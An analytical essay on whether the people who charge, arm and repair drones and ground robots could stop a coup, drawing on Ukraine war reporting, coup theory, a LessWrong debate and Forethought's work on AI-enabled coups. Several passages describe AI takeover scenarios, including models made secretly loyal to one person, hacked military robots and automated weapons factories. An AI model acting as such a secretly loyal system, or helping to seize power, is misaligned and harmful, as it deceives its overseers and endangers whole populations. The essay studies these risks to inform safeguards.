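# The human support that drone and robot forces need, and whether it is a check on coups

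## What keeps an uncrewed force running, and what coups have needed

An uncrewed system is a drone, ground robot or boat with no person aboard. Most of those now used in war have a human pilot who steers them remotely, by radio or a long cable. Armies have used such machines for decades, but they became a main weapon in the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Drone strikes account for about 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to Jorge Rivero, who interviewed Ukrainian marines in January 2025 for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

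Anyone who wanted to seize a state by force has so far needed soldiers, and soldiers can refuse. An uncrewed force takes soldiers out of the most dangerous places and needs fewer people to carry out violence directly, but it still needs many others to support it. Whether those others could stop a coup depends on what work they do and on why coups succeed or fail.

### One drone, from delivery to strike

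An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small drone whose pilot wears goggles and sees through its camera. A strike usually destroys the drone. It leaves the factory more or less able to fly, but it still needs work before it is ready.

Engineers in the receiving unit first sort each batch of drones by frame size and by the radio frequencies that carry the controls and video, as a platoon commander explains in the International Legion for the Defence of Ukraine's *How FPV drones are prepared for combat missions*. They then test the drones. *From repair to innovation* describes the frontline workshop of Taisra, an attack-drone company, where checking the video, controls and motors takes up to five minutes. An engineer spends another 15 to 30 minutes changing frequencies and settings, soldering in the board that fires the charge and fitting propellers, then shelves the drone as ready to deliver.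 The team test-flies drones from unfamiliar makers in a field and can get through 15 to 20 in half a day.

The same engineers rewrite firmware, the built-in software that runs a drone's motors, radio and navigation. Taisra's pilots realised that Russian units were locating their launch points from the strong signal at take-off. The engineers changed the code so that a pilot could launch with the transmitter at minimum power and turn it up in flight, then loaded the new version onto every drone.

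Rivero found that workshop soldiers also build battery packs and test old ones. Somebody has to charge the batteries, which takes electricity close to the front. Crews of the heavy bomber drones, which return and fly again, bring their own power supply. Ukrinform's *MoD details training of heavy drone operators* lists generators, charging stations, massive batteries and a pickup truck among their equipment.

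Next, the drones and their crew have to reach a launch position. A reporter for The Washington Times (2026) rode out with one crew at the end of its shift, with rifles pointed out of the truck windows in case of enemy drones. The reporter described the drive in and out as one of the riskier parts of the job. RSI Europe, a drone maker that trains such teams, considers a driver the minimum addition to any team that moves around.

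A munitions technician arms the drone at the position. The Unmanned Systems Forces' recruiting notice, *Munitions Technician (Drone Loader)*, lists the duties as fitting the warhead, checking the fuzes and firing circuits before every flight, and accounting for the explosives. RSI Europe says this is often the most dangerous role in a team that works from a fixed position, because the technician has to go out to the drone while the others can stay under cover. Some units combine this job with drone assembly. The Ukrainian Ground Forces' *UAV Master Technician* advertises for one person to assemble and configure strike drones and then arm them in the mission area.

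The pilot now flies the drone while a navigator directs, using a second video feed from a reconnaissance drone and target data from the operations centre. If the signal needs a relay drone, another pilot flies that. The former Slovak officer Jakub Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, put the time from request to impact at about 15 minutes in good conditions. He also found that a quarter of the drones had a fault that stopped them from taking off, which crews usually discovered only while preparing to launch. In about one sortie (a single mission by one machine) in ten, the drone reached its target but the warhead failed to go off. These are one team's figures from 2024 and 2025, and manufacturing has probably improved since, but such failures are why the workshops exist. Russia has workshops too. Korneev (2026), in the Izvestia newspaper article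 *Техника из печати*, describes field workshops that assemble, repair and upgrade drones around the clock.

### One ground robot, out and back

A ground robot is meant to survive its mission, so people have to load, drive and repair it repeatedly. Most ground robots carry supplies to the front and wounded soldiers back. *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'* (Indyukhova, 2026) describes a mission by one that its unit had nicknamed Dream. Around midnight, near the Kupiansk front, soldiers hurriedly loaded the unit's robots with quadcopters, combat gear, food and fuel. A pilot 40 kilometres away drove Dream, while a crew at another post flew a reconnaissance drone above it. Halfway along the route, the pilot stopped the robot because of an enemy drone, and about an hour later an attack set the cargo on fire. The commander expected his mechanics to be able to repair Dream,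 which had already survived two hits.

Someone has to recover a disabled robot. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian soldiers show evacuation of their wounded robot comrade from the frontline* reports on a battalion near Pokrovsk whose soldiers go out to do this. The robot then goes to a technician, who finds the fault, checks the electronics, power supply and mechanical parts, repairs what has failed, prepares the machine for its next task and records the work, according to the Ukrainian Ground Forces' *Master Technician, UGV Repair* (a UGV is an uncrewed ground vehicle). According to *Inside a Secret Workshop Near Kharkiv, Ukrainian Soldiers Build Robots*, some machines go back into service the same day, and one serviceman in a Khartiia Brigade workshop estimated that about 90 percent of a robot's components survive a hit that stops it.

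Frontline workshops cannot fix everything. Taisra's engineers send large bomber drones back to the manufacturer when the software fails or a machine crashes for no clear reason, so part of the support work happens in factories far from any fighting.

### The logistics tail and two kinds of autonomy

Soldiers use "logistics tail" to mean the people, supplies and equipment that keep fighting units working but do not themselves fight. The support crew are the people in the tail who charge, repair, arm, transport, configure or update the drones and robots. Pilots are counted separately, but munitions technicians belong to the support crew even though they share a dugout with the pilots.

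An enemy can stop a force by cutting its supply lines. Watling (2025) observed in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that defenders often find it easier to hit the people and vehicles bringing supplies than the troops in contact, and that attackers then outrun their supplies and lose momentum. Uncrewed forces also depend on supply. Jajcay warned that an army which adds drones to its artillery will have two logistics chains competing for resources. The number of Ukrainian units using ground robots doubled between January and June 2026, and Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* lists repair infrastructure and spare parts among the things that had not kept up.

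The phrase "autonomous weapons" usually refers to the decision to shoot, so discussions of them tend to overlook the support they need. Lethal autonomy is a machine's ability to select and attack a target without a human decision. Operational autonomy is a whole force's ability to keep itself supplied, repaired, armed and deployed without human labour. A machine can have the first while the force around it lacks the second. The drone news site DroneXL relayed a statement by the AI company Anthropic that a freelance Russian team had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to build software for swarms of kamikaze drones. The software picks targets, including people, and gives no human a veto. A drone running it would have lethal autonomy, but somebody would still have to charge it, fit a warhead and drive it to within range.

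Most machines at the front have less independence than that. AI lets some drones recognise targets and fly on after they lose their signal, though Ukraine insists that people will still make the targeting decisions, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Ground robots depend on their operators throughout, an official of Ukraine's defence-technology agency Brave1 says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine builds its ground robots for the kill zone*. In 2025 a robot with a heavy machine gun held a section of the front for 45 days with no infantry beside it, but it too relied on people. Its commander confirmed the story to the Kyiv Post during a visit that included his unit's repair shops.

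### Why a coup needs some people to act and many to stand aside

An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to threaten it. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) model this problem with two players, a ruler and a general. A coup succeeds with probability θm/(θm + 1), where θ is the general's competence relative to the ruler's and m is his military resources relative to the ruler's own defences. A general who matches the ruler in both has an even chance of success, and one with equal competence but three times the resources has a 75% chance. The ruler cannot simply cut the general's resources, because the general also needs them to fight outside enemies. McMahon and Slantchev show that a severe outside threat helps keep the general loyal if both players know how severe it is, because a general who seizes power must then face the threat himself.

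In this model, nobody below the general makes a choice, and the force m fights when he decides it should. Real coup plotters have had to worry about what that force would do.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh centred his book *Seizing Power* (2014) on that worry. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) quotes his definition of a coup attempt as an overt move by part of the state's military, police or security forces to overthrow the government. The attempt succeeds if it displaces the government for at least a week and a substantively different one takes over. The definition leaves out popular uprisings, civil wars, attacks by mercenaries and mutinies over pay. It also leaves out a president who turns the army on parliament to stay in office, although he needs obedient soldiers as much as a plotter does.

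"Some part" can be very small. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-proofing*, quotes the strategist Edward Luttwak's classic account, in which plotters infiltrate "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and use it to cut the government off from the rest. This can work because officials and soldiers in a modern bureaucracy routinely carry out orders that reach them from the proper source at the proper level, so whoever captures the source gains control of most of the apparatus. Luttwak (2016), in *Coup d’État*, a handbook first published in 1968, therefore focuses on the few units that could reach the capital in time to affect the outcome, since distant divisions matter little if the coup is over before they arrive. He also lists only a few facilities: broadcasting stations, telecommunications, the roads into the city, the airport and the main government buildings.

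The plotters' own troops are nearly always a small fraction of the armed forces, and the rest could crush them. A coup therefore needs a few armed people to act and a great many others not to. Luttwak's method for keeping the others from acting is mostly speed and secrecy. Singh thought this made coups too much like battles, but he also rejected the view that they resemble elections, in which officers back the side whose cause they prefer.

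He treats coups as coordination games, situations in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. An officer who picks the losing side may face prison or a firing squad. Suppose L is the harm to an officer of ending up on the losing side, d is the harm to him of helping plotters he dislikes, and q is the probability he gives the coup of succeeding. He does better by joining whenever q is greater than 1/2 + d/(2L). If d is a fifth of L, he joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 60 percent chance. The heavier the punishment, the less his opinion of the plotters affects his choice and the more the choice depends on q, which reflects his guess about what his colleagues will do.

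So plotters try to raise q. A review in Australian Outlook explains that they bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact". They seize the radio station for this reason. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) summarizes the evidence, which includes a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and long interviews in Ghana. Most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took.

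In Moscow in August 1991, this mechanism worked against the plotters. The hardliners who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. Yeltsin's side spread claims, many of them untrue, that soldiers were deserting the junta in large numbers. The junta's members called off the assault on the parliament at the last moment because they had become almost certain that their troops would disobey.

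Orbach, a historian of failed coups in Germany and Japan, accepts the coordination theory in outline but thinks Singh pushed it too far. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. After that, no one of consequence could support the rebels, because officers held the emperor's word sacred. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels captured a television station and made their broadcast, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. In terms of the formula, d is sometimes very large. This matters for anyone who counts on refusal, because people who only follow the expected winner will refuse only when they think others will.

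None of these accounts covers mechanics in much detail. Capozza's *When Coups Win* models a person's weight in a coup as the product of arms, command and proximity, and concludes that sheer numbers of people add nothing. A technician in a drone workshop has proximity and handles arms, but commands nobody. If he has any weight, it is because the machines do not run without him.

A veto player is a person or group whose refusal is enough to stop an action. A munitions technician who refuses to fit a warhead is not a veto player if the pilot can fit it. All the technicians in a battalion may together be a veto player even if no single technician is.

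A worker who opposes a coup can refuse a task, do it badly on purpose, or warn others. Open refusal tells the plotters at once that they must replace or coerce the worker. Sabotage can be harder to detect. The International Legion's engineers check which way each propeller spins, because a drone with one turning the wrong way flips over at take-off. Where a quarter of drones fail before launch anyway, a deliberate fault of that sort would be hard to tell from an accident. But the saboteur has to spoil many machines to make a difference, and the more that fail, the less accidental the failures look. A worker can also tell a loyal commander, a member of parliament or a journalist what is being prepared. This doesn't depend on withholding labour, so even a worker whom the plotters could replace in an hour can do it, and if Singh is right about expectations, it could do the most damage of the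 three. But it works only if the worker has figured out what the machines are for and somebody who hears the warning is able to act.

Soldiers have had all of these options, and coup plotters have had to plan around them. If machines replace the soldiers, will the people who maintain the machines have the same power to refuse?

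## The case that support crews keep a human check in place

One argument that support crews will keep a human check in place comes from a June 2013 thread on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The thread began with a post called *Near-Term Risk*, which responded to a talk by the novelist Daniel Suarez, *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot* (2013). Suarez argued that in 1400 a few men with armour and castles could dominate a population, and power was centralized. In his account, gunpowder made the number of fighters matter more, so rulers came to depend on more of their people and began to share power with them. Suarez feared that autonomous weapons would reverse this because so few people could fight a war with them. In the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, he warns that "they risk re-centralizing power into very few hands".

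The post's author added that a would-be tyrant has to persuade soldiers because they can revolt, whereas drones do whatever he orders.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt had the same worry decades earlier. In a passage from "On Violence" that opens the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she wrote that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". But she was imagining robots that eliminate the human factor completely, and several LessWrong commenters thought real robots would come nowhere near doing so.

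### Fuelled, loaded and launched

One commenter replied that a tyrant with drones would still need people for logistics, maintenance and programming: "Possibly a smaller number than with soldiers, but not that small". He meant to be reassuring, but he guessed that drones might triple the chance of such a takeover, from 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent.

The post's author estimated how many people a robot army would need by assuming it required as many programmers as Microsoft employed and as many engineers and factory workers as Boeing employed. That comes to 269,511 people, or 0.22 percent of the 120 million Americans fit for military service. Doubling the figure to allow for maintenance and logistics gives about one in 200 of those Americans, and the author thought a tyrant could find that many.

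A commenter whom others in the thread call Rolf objected that the author had divided by 120 million, when the US armed forces have only a few million members. He thought 5 percent was a much better estimate. Both percentages come from a guess about two companies' payrolls, so neither is very reliable. For Rolf's purposes, the absolute number matters more, because it is the number of people a plotter has to win over.

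His main objection was that the author had confused lethal autonomy with operational autonomy. He described a robot that decides whom to kill as just a weapon whose operator is far away when it kills. Someone still has to load, fuel and launch it and point it roughly towards the enemy, he argued, and "you still have to convince the people doing the work". He also said that a Predator drone needs more people than a fighter aircraft, but others in the thread disputed this.

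A later comment, apparently also Rolf's, extended the argument from labour to planning. Machines that could kill without a human decision already existed, he wrote, but no program could decide where to put the robot, its ammunition and its fuel. He guessed that this would remain true for at least twenty years, until 2033 or later. Another commenter expected the US Air Force to take people out of the decisions on a single plane's flights around 2045, and out of a whole squadron, including its maintenance and command, around 2065. He expected this never to happen above squadron level. So even the people making this argument thought that part of it would eventually stop being true.

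### Can the machines coerce their own crews?

The post's author answered that once killer robots exist, whoever controls them can use them to coerce the maintenance and logistics workers.

Rolf asked how a plotter could coerce the crew of a drone base. The plotter can't credibly threaten them with that base's own drones, because the crew would have to launch the drones. The threat has to come from somewhere else, so the plotter must order the people at another base to attack. But then, Rolf wrote, "you've started a civil war in your own armed forces".

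The same problem comes up at the next base. To coerce crew A, the plotters need working machines that A does not look after, so they need crew B. If B is unwilling too, they need crew C to threaten B. The chain can end only with a crew that serves without being threatened by the machines, and the plotters have to win that crew over with money, belief, lies or some other kind of threat. Rolf's picture assumes that a crew can use its machines, or at least disable them. Disabling them is easier, because a technician who has no access to the flight controls can still take out the battery.

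The author replied that the willing crew might be small, because a small group operating a few drones could coerce a larger group into operating more, and those drones could coerce a still larger group. Whether this works depends on g, the number of unwilling workers whom the plotters can control with the machines that one worker keeps running. If g is 3, then 100 willing workers can control 300 unwilling ones, whose machines can control another 900, and coercion spreads through the force. If g is one half, the same 100 can control 50, who add another 25, and the total never passes 200. The author likewise said that the outcome depends on how many people the weapons can subdue compared with how many it takes to operate them.

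Rolf asked why any of this should work better with drones than with rifles. One man with a rifle can also guard several prisoners, and dictators have always used loyal units to frighten the others. Drones are a new danger only if g is higher for them than for riflemen. Sabotage lowers g, because an unwilling worker under guard can still fit a propeller the wrong way round, and the plotters need guards who would notice.

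Rolf also used the comparison with rifles to question the author's evidence that people would go along with a tyrant. The author had cited Hitler's rise and the Milgram experiments, in which volunteers obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Rolf asked why, if people are that compliant, we don't already have oppressive societies run with plain old rifles. (Some societies are run that way, but he presumably meant countries like the United States.) A tyrant needs robots only if many people would refuse to obey, and in that case technicians may refuse as soldiers do. To answer this, the author would need to show that technicians differ from soldiers in some way. There may be fewer of them to persuade, or a person who would not shoot a protester may be willing to charge a battery.

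### The military version

Commanders and scholars who have never heard of this debate about coups also think that uncrewed forces depend on many people, though they are concerned with winning wars.

Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, says the system around a drone matters more than the model, according to DroneXL's summary of his March 2026 interview with The Economist. He says each pilot who makes a kill needs "a whole machine" working behind him, with 15 interlocking functions that include jamming, surveillance, mine-laying and the production of explosives. If he is right, a coup plotter who seized his drones would gain very little without his people.

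The people involved are few by the standards of an army. Brovdi's forces make up 2 percent of the Ukrainian army's headcount and account for more than a third of Russian losses. But 2 percent of a large army is far more people than a plotter could let in on a secret. Russia's drone forces have passed 100,000 personnel, according to Brovdi in The Kyiv Independent.

Many of the people who support drone forces are civilians. In *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe*, Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) drew on interviews with twelve people, including pilots, drone-school instructors, a senior commander and government advisers. They concluded that the results come more from "the crew", meaning soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools, than from the drones. They report that soldering one FPV drone takes up to 45 minutes, and a pilot told them that his unit needed hundreds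 a week. At 300 a week, soldering for that one unit would take up to 225 hours, the full-time work of nearly six people.

Their interviews also show why people do this work. Press reports usually price an FPV drone at about $500, which leaves out labour because many volunteers work for free. One volunteer instructor, who also flies combat missions, would not build drones for foreign countries without pay. The senior commander estimated that 80 percent of the people involved in the war are civilians and said that "for these people, this is their war". This is probably the best evidence for the optimistic view, because people who volunteer to defend their country can stop working for a general who turns the drones on the capital. However, Matlack and colleagues do not discuss coups, and crews of conscripts or paid contractors would have different reasons for serving.

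In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay make a more general argument about AI, based on the economics of complements. When one good gets cheaper, demand rises for the things people use with it, as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning makes prediction, meaning filling in missing information, easier, and so raises the value of judgment, which means deciding what is worth achieving and what to avoid. They see a precedent in earlier military technology, which moved human labour to other tasks more than it eliminated it. Guided weapons, for example, let armies fight with smaller forces but required more complex command.

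Some of the human work they have in mind is support work. They expect a junior soldier in an AI-equipped force to need the skills of "a talented hacker", and they think people will have to "constantly reconfigure and repair complex AI systems". Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), concludes that military reliance on AI will make the human element in war "even more important, not less".

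Rolf could use only part of this. Goldfarb and Lindsay name logistics and administration as the military work best suited to automation, because the data are plentiful and the goals are clear. They also see an exception to their rule about judgment. Where people can specify in advance what a machine should do in each situation, decisions tend to move to the top of the organization: "The commander commands, and the machines faithfully execute." A plotter would want that arrangement. The reprogramming also depends less on human programmers than it did in 2020, since Russian freelancers used Claude Code to build software for drone swarms.

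### Four premises

Nobody quoted here sets the argument out formally. Its conclusion is that a small group cannot use an uncrewed force against its own country without the cooperation of a much larger one, and it takes four premises to get there:

1. The support work is indispensable. Without it, the machines stop before the plotters have won.
2. Only people can do it.
3. Those people would know what they were serving, and would know early enough to act.
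4. Enough of them would refuse together.

If the crews' work is not indispensable, or can wait until after the coup, they can't stop the coup by refusing to do it. The plotters Luttwak describes aim to finish before distant divisions can reach the capital, and a drone charged and armed one day can fly the next. The crews might still have power later, because a junta that took the capital with machines prepared in advance would need people to recharge and repair them if it wanted to hold the country for a year. In that case the crews could make a coup hard to sustain, even though they couldn't prevent it.

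If machines can do all the support crew's work, what the crew knows or wants no longer matters. Rolf's argument could still apply to the people who maintain the maintenance robots, make their parts or update their software. If robots take over only 90 percent of a thousand-person crew's work, the remaining hundred people are as indispensable as the thousand were, and each has more power to stop the force. But plotters then have only a hundred people to recruit, deceive or frighten.

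The LessWrong author was most troubled by the premise about knowledge, and wrote that the number of employees aware of the true aim "might be the key question". The author imagined a government that builds robots just short of lethal autonomy, tells the workforce that the robots are for something else, and has a handful of people alter the software at the end. Another commenter thought such a conspiracy would be unworkable because many people would have to work together for decades. A smaller deception might be enough, though. A munitions technician knows that he is arming a drone, but he may not know whether it will hit mutineers, as his commander says, or the parliament's guards. Workers who learn the truth only afterwards can still stop work, so a deception secures their obedience only for a time.

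The remaining way for crews to stop a coup is to refuse together. Suppose a force has 40 support crews and the plotters need 10 of them. At least 31 crews must then refuse to deny the plotters the labour they need. A crew that refuses alone is punished without stopping the coup. Crews therefore face the same problem as Singh's officers. They may all oppose the coup but keep working because each expects the others to keep working. Rolf's regress gives a reason to doubt that the plotters could force the 31 back to work. Expectations can also work in the crews' favour, as they did against the Moscow plotters of 1991. A junta that expected its drones to go unused might never attempt a coup.

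A plotter doesn't need any of these premises to be completely false. A three-day supply of charged drones, robots that do half the repairs and a cover story that lasts until the second evening might be enough together, even if none would be alone.

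## The case that the check disappears

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could one day let a single person carry out a coup without any human help. Forethought is an Oxford organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI. Like Rolf, the LessWrong commenter, they start from the fact that rulers depend on other people. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for the 80,000 Hours podcast, gave the example of Vladimir Putin, who can't collect Russia's taxes or hold the army's guns himself. Rolf expected that dependence to last for decades because somebody has to fuel and load the machines, but Davidson and his co-authors expect machines to end it.

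A plotter might escape dependence on support crews in three ways: robots might do the crews' work, people might do it without agreeing to a coup, or the coup might be over before the machines need more support. Any one of these could be enough. Each rests on different assumptions, so evidence against one does not refute the others.

### Robots that look after robots

Forethought's argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and other skills useful for seizing power. Forethought also assumes that AI can do physical work by controlling robots that "fully replace human soldiers and manual labourers". If that is right, robot technicians can charge and repair the robot soldiers, and the support work no longer requires people.

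The paper offers little evidence for this assumption. It cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 an hour once factories make them in large numbers. It also acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

They describe four ways to get control of an automated force. A head of state could insist on robots that obey him even when his orders are illegal. An AI developer could make a model secretly loyal to himself, and the model could pass that loyalty on to the weapons it helps design. A hacker could take over some of a military's machines and disable others. Or someone could build an army in secret. The head of state, the developer and the hacker take over machines the military already owns. Unless the military has automated its workshops too, they also inherit its support crews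 and have to get them to work.

The secret army is the only case in which the plotter has to build a force from scratch. Today anyone who raises a private army needs many workers for a long time, and somebody will notice. Forethought argues that once AI can do both the thinking and the physical work, it could design and manufacture weapons without people. A head of state might abuse military procurement to build a personal guard. The head of an AI company with a near monopoly might build robot factories for civilian use and then convert them to military production. Forethought therefore wants regulators to judge a factory by what it could make, whatever its owner says it is for.

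Davidson was more cautious about this in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He imagined automated factories, perhaps built as part of a military research project, that quickly produced very powerful drones. He called it "basically unclear" whether this would work, because it depends on what a superintelligent AI could achieve with "a relatively small amount of physical infrastructure". Even these factories would need electricity, chips and explosives, and if people provided those inputs, some of them could notice what the factories were making.

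The paper discusses manufacturing but barely mentions maintenance. Its appendix on military AI proposes several safeguards. Different officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, or several people could have to approve orders to a large group. Militaries could buy from several suppliers. People could hold a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI behaving well. None of these safeguards involves the people who charge, arm or repair the weapons. Yet a technician who can take out a battery can already shut a weapon down without relying on the AI, and a hacker can't disable him remotely. A military that followed the appendix but automated its workshops would lose this check.

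Davidson skips over the same people in the interview. Filan asked whether a weapons manufacturer with plenty of fighter planes had ever staged a coup. Davidson knew of none, explaining that manufacturers need soldiers to use their weapons and that several companies would have to collude. With autonomous weapons, he said, a company would be "making all parts that are necessary for the military force". But the company would still need people or machines to fuel and load its pilotless fighters.

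He later called it a simplification to imagine robot soldiers replacing human soldiers one for one. He expects hundreds of AI systems controlling hundreds of different pieces of equipment, which would make it hard for a plotter to keep secret control of them all. The variety would also make the support work harder to automate, since different equipment needs different spare parts and repairs.

The best reply to the replacement argument is that robots themselves need a lot of repair. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI could keep itself going if every human died, which would mean running the mines, power plants, chip factories and robots it depends on. Cotra, of the AI research group METR, thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robots, gives it less than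 a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

Lee doubts that robots' hands are good enough. He also points out that a human body can work for decades, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out is not worth buying. He once visited a company whose delivery robots worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later they were not, and he suspects the labour of maintaining them was part of the reason. He argues that even a robot that can do 99 percent of a job needs a person there for the remaining 1 percent. Cotra thinks robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do, and that companies will train AI on skilled physical jobs because it is profitable.

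Lee's objection is weaker against a coup than against the scenario he was discussing. A plotter with a warehouse full of spare parts doesn't need to run a mine in Chile or have cheap robots. Lee conceded that an AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could manage with ones that broke down every week, by repairing or replacing them. So robots could become good enough to keep a small force going for a few weeks, at great expense, long before they could replace human workers across the economy.

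### Why a few battalions might be enough

A plotter may not have to wait until the whole military is automated. Forethought argues that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. In a footnote, it cites examples from the political scientist Erica De Bruin: 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. It also cites the 150 soldiers who overthrew Léon M'Ba in Gabon, but French troops put him back in office within days, so that coup failed by Singh's definition.

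Filan found it hard to believe that a small part of an army could win, since two thirds of it ought to beat one third. Davidson answered with Singh's theory that a tenth of the army can win if it convinces each of the others that everyone else has joined. He applied the same reasoning to machines, and said on AXRP that a plotter would win if 10 percent of a robot army were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

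The description of Davidson's interview for 80,000 Hours suggests that "maybe only 10,000 obedient military drones could seize power". If these were like the FPV drones that Taisra's workshop prepares, at 20 to 35 minutes each, a hundred engineers could check and configure them all in 33 to 58 working hours apiece. (Davidson probably has more capable machines in mind, and this leaves out the charging, arming and driving.)

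But automating a tenth of an army could mean replacing everyone in one unit out of ten, including the technicians, or replacing one person in ten throughout the army. Only the first gives a plotter a force that runs without people. Ukraine's drone units are closer to the second, since they have moved people out of the trenches and kept many of them in workshops. The examples from Dahomey and Ghana therefore show that a plotter might need few machines, and so a small crew, but not that he can do without a crew.

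### Work from people who never agreed to a coup

If the crew is a few hundred people, a plotter may be able to get their labour without their support. He might deceive them, pay them, frighten them or replace them.

He might not even need to deceive them about much. In one kind of coup Davidson describes, an elected US president openly removes the limits on his own power. During a crisis with China, the president insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. Davidson told AXRP that this would violate the spirit of the Constitution, but that he could not be confident its text forbids it. The president then ignores the courts a little more each year, and when people protest, he sends drones to clear the streets. Filan remarked that at some point anyone who resisted would be the one doing the coup. A technician would have the same job throughout, and every order he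 received would come from his lawful commander.

Some commenters in the LessWrong thread argued that an individual could take control of a robot army after a country had built it in the usual way, with taxpayers' money and willing workers who had agreed only to national defence. They were replying to a commenter who had calculated that hiring one American in 200 at Microsoft salaries would cost $150 billion a year, which no private tyrant could afford.

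Fear might make the remaining workers comply. In the LessWrong author's scenario, a few drones are used to coerce a larger crew, who then run more drones. The coercion spreads only if g, the number of unwilling workers that one worker's machines can control, is greater than 1. Rolf thought that drones needed too many people for this. The author replied that the number a Predator needs today doesn't matter, because engineers will keep reducing it. Suppose g is now one half, so that the coercion soon dies out. If each technician could look after three times as many machines, and each machine could still control the same number of people, g would be 1.5 and the coercion would spread.

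AI could also make individual workers easier to replace. Cotra asked Lee to imagine unskilled workers with cameras on their heads and earpieces, through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee thought this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, although he hoped people would not put up with it. He thought running a whole economy this way would take tens of millions of workers. A drone workshop would need far fewer. If anyone with two working hands could replace a technician who refused, threatening to quit would have little effect. Sabotage would also be harder, because an AI that knows how to fit a propeller could see through the camera if a worker fitted it the wrong way round.

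A hacker may not need to approach the support workers. In Forethought's hacking scenario, a president who faces opposition from the legislature breaks into the military's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. Human crews might have charged and armed all those robots the day before, for their proper commander. The crews would discover that they had helped the president only when the robots left or stopped responding.

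Every worker the plotter deceives, pays or threatens could also warn others. Davidson makes this point himself about AI companies. He told AXRP that if a company asked its staff to keep quiet about a coup, the plan would backfire, because the staff are part of the wider society and talk about remarkable things. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that secretly tampering with a model like GPT-5 would be hard while hundreds of people were helping to develop it. He fears the automation of AI research partly because it would remove those people. By the same reasoning, a drone force with hundreds of technicians has hundreds of potential whistleblowers. Automating the workshops would remove them, which would be dangerous even if the technicians would never have gone on strike.

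Warnings are much less useful against a president who acts openly, since there is no secret to reveal. The crews' best chance might then come after the first attack on protesters, when they could no longer believe that the drones were only for national defence. They would still have to refuse together. The LessWrong author doubted that they would, because people who don't realise that most others oppose a tyrant will probably comply to survive.

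### Over before the machines need servicing

Even an indispensable crew cannot stop a coup that ends before its next shift. Singh's theory suggests that coups can be that quick because plotters need to change what people expect, which takes much less time than defeating an army. Davidson described a tactic from Singh's book in which the plotters call a meeting of senior officers, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see if anyone objects. If no one does, the struggle may be over by the end of the meeting.

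Davidson expects a president with a robot army to show as little force as he can, because he would want people to keep treating him as legitimate. A coup that succeeded this way would barely use its machines. Robots standing outside a parliament don't face the artillery and jamming that destroy them in Ukraine, so Ukrainian loss rates may greatly overstate how much support a coup would need.

How long a stockpile lasts depends mainly on how much resistance it meets. Suppose plotters start with N working machines, lose a fraction a of those remaining each day, and need at least m to stay in control. Without repairs or replacements, they have enough for ln(N/m) / −ln(1 − a) days. With 1,000 machines and a minimum of 200, they can last about 31 days if they lose 5 percent a day, but only four and a half if they lose 30 percent. These rates are invented, but whenever losses are heavy, a bigger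 stockpile adds little time. At 30 percent a day, doubling it to 2,000 machines adds less than two days. A crew's refusal therefore matters most when somebody else is fighting back. If everyone else gives in on the first evening, the plotters may not need the technicians.

One reply is that someone has to get the stockpile ready. Crews told to charge and arm a thousand machines near the capital, with no enemy in sight, might wonder why. A plotter could avoid the question by keeping the machines ready all the time, if batteries and munitions stay usable long enough. He might also wait for a war or a large exercise, when the same preparations would look normal.

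The other reply is that seizing power is easier than keeping it. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back, because the country could not function without the rest of society's cooperation. He added that sufficiently powerful AI might replace the people who would not cooperate. So a stockpile can get a plotter through the first weeks, but to stay in power he needs robots that can do the support work or people willing to go back to it. Getting people back may be easy, because if crews are like Singh's officers, many who refused on the first day will return once they think the new government has won.

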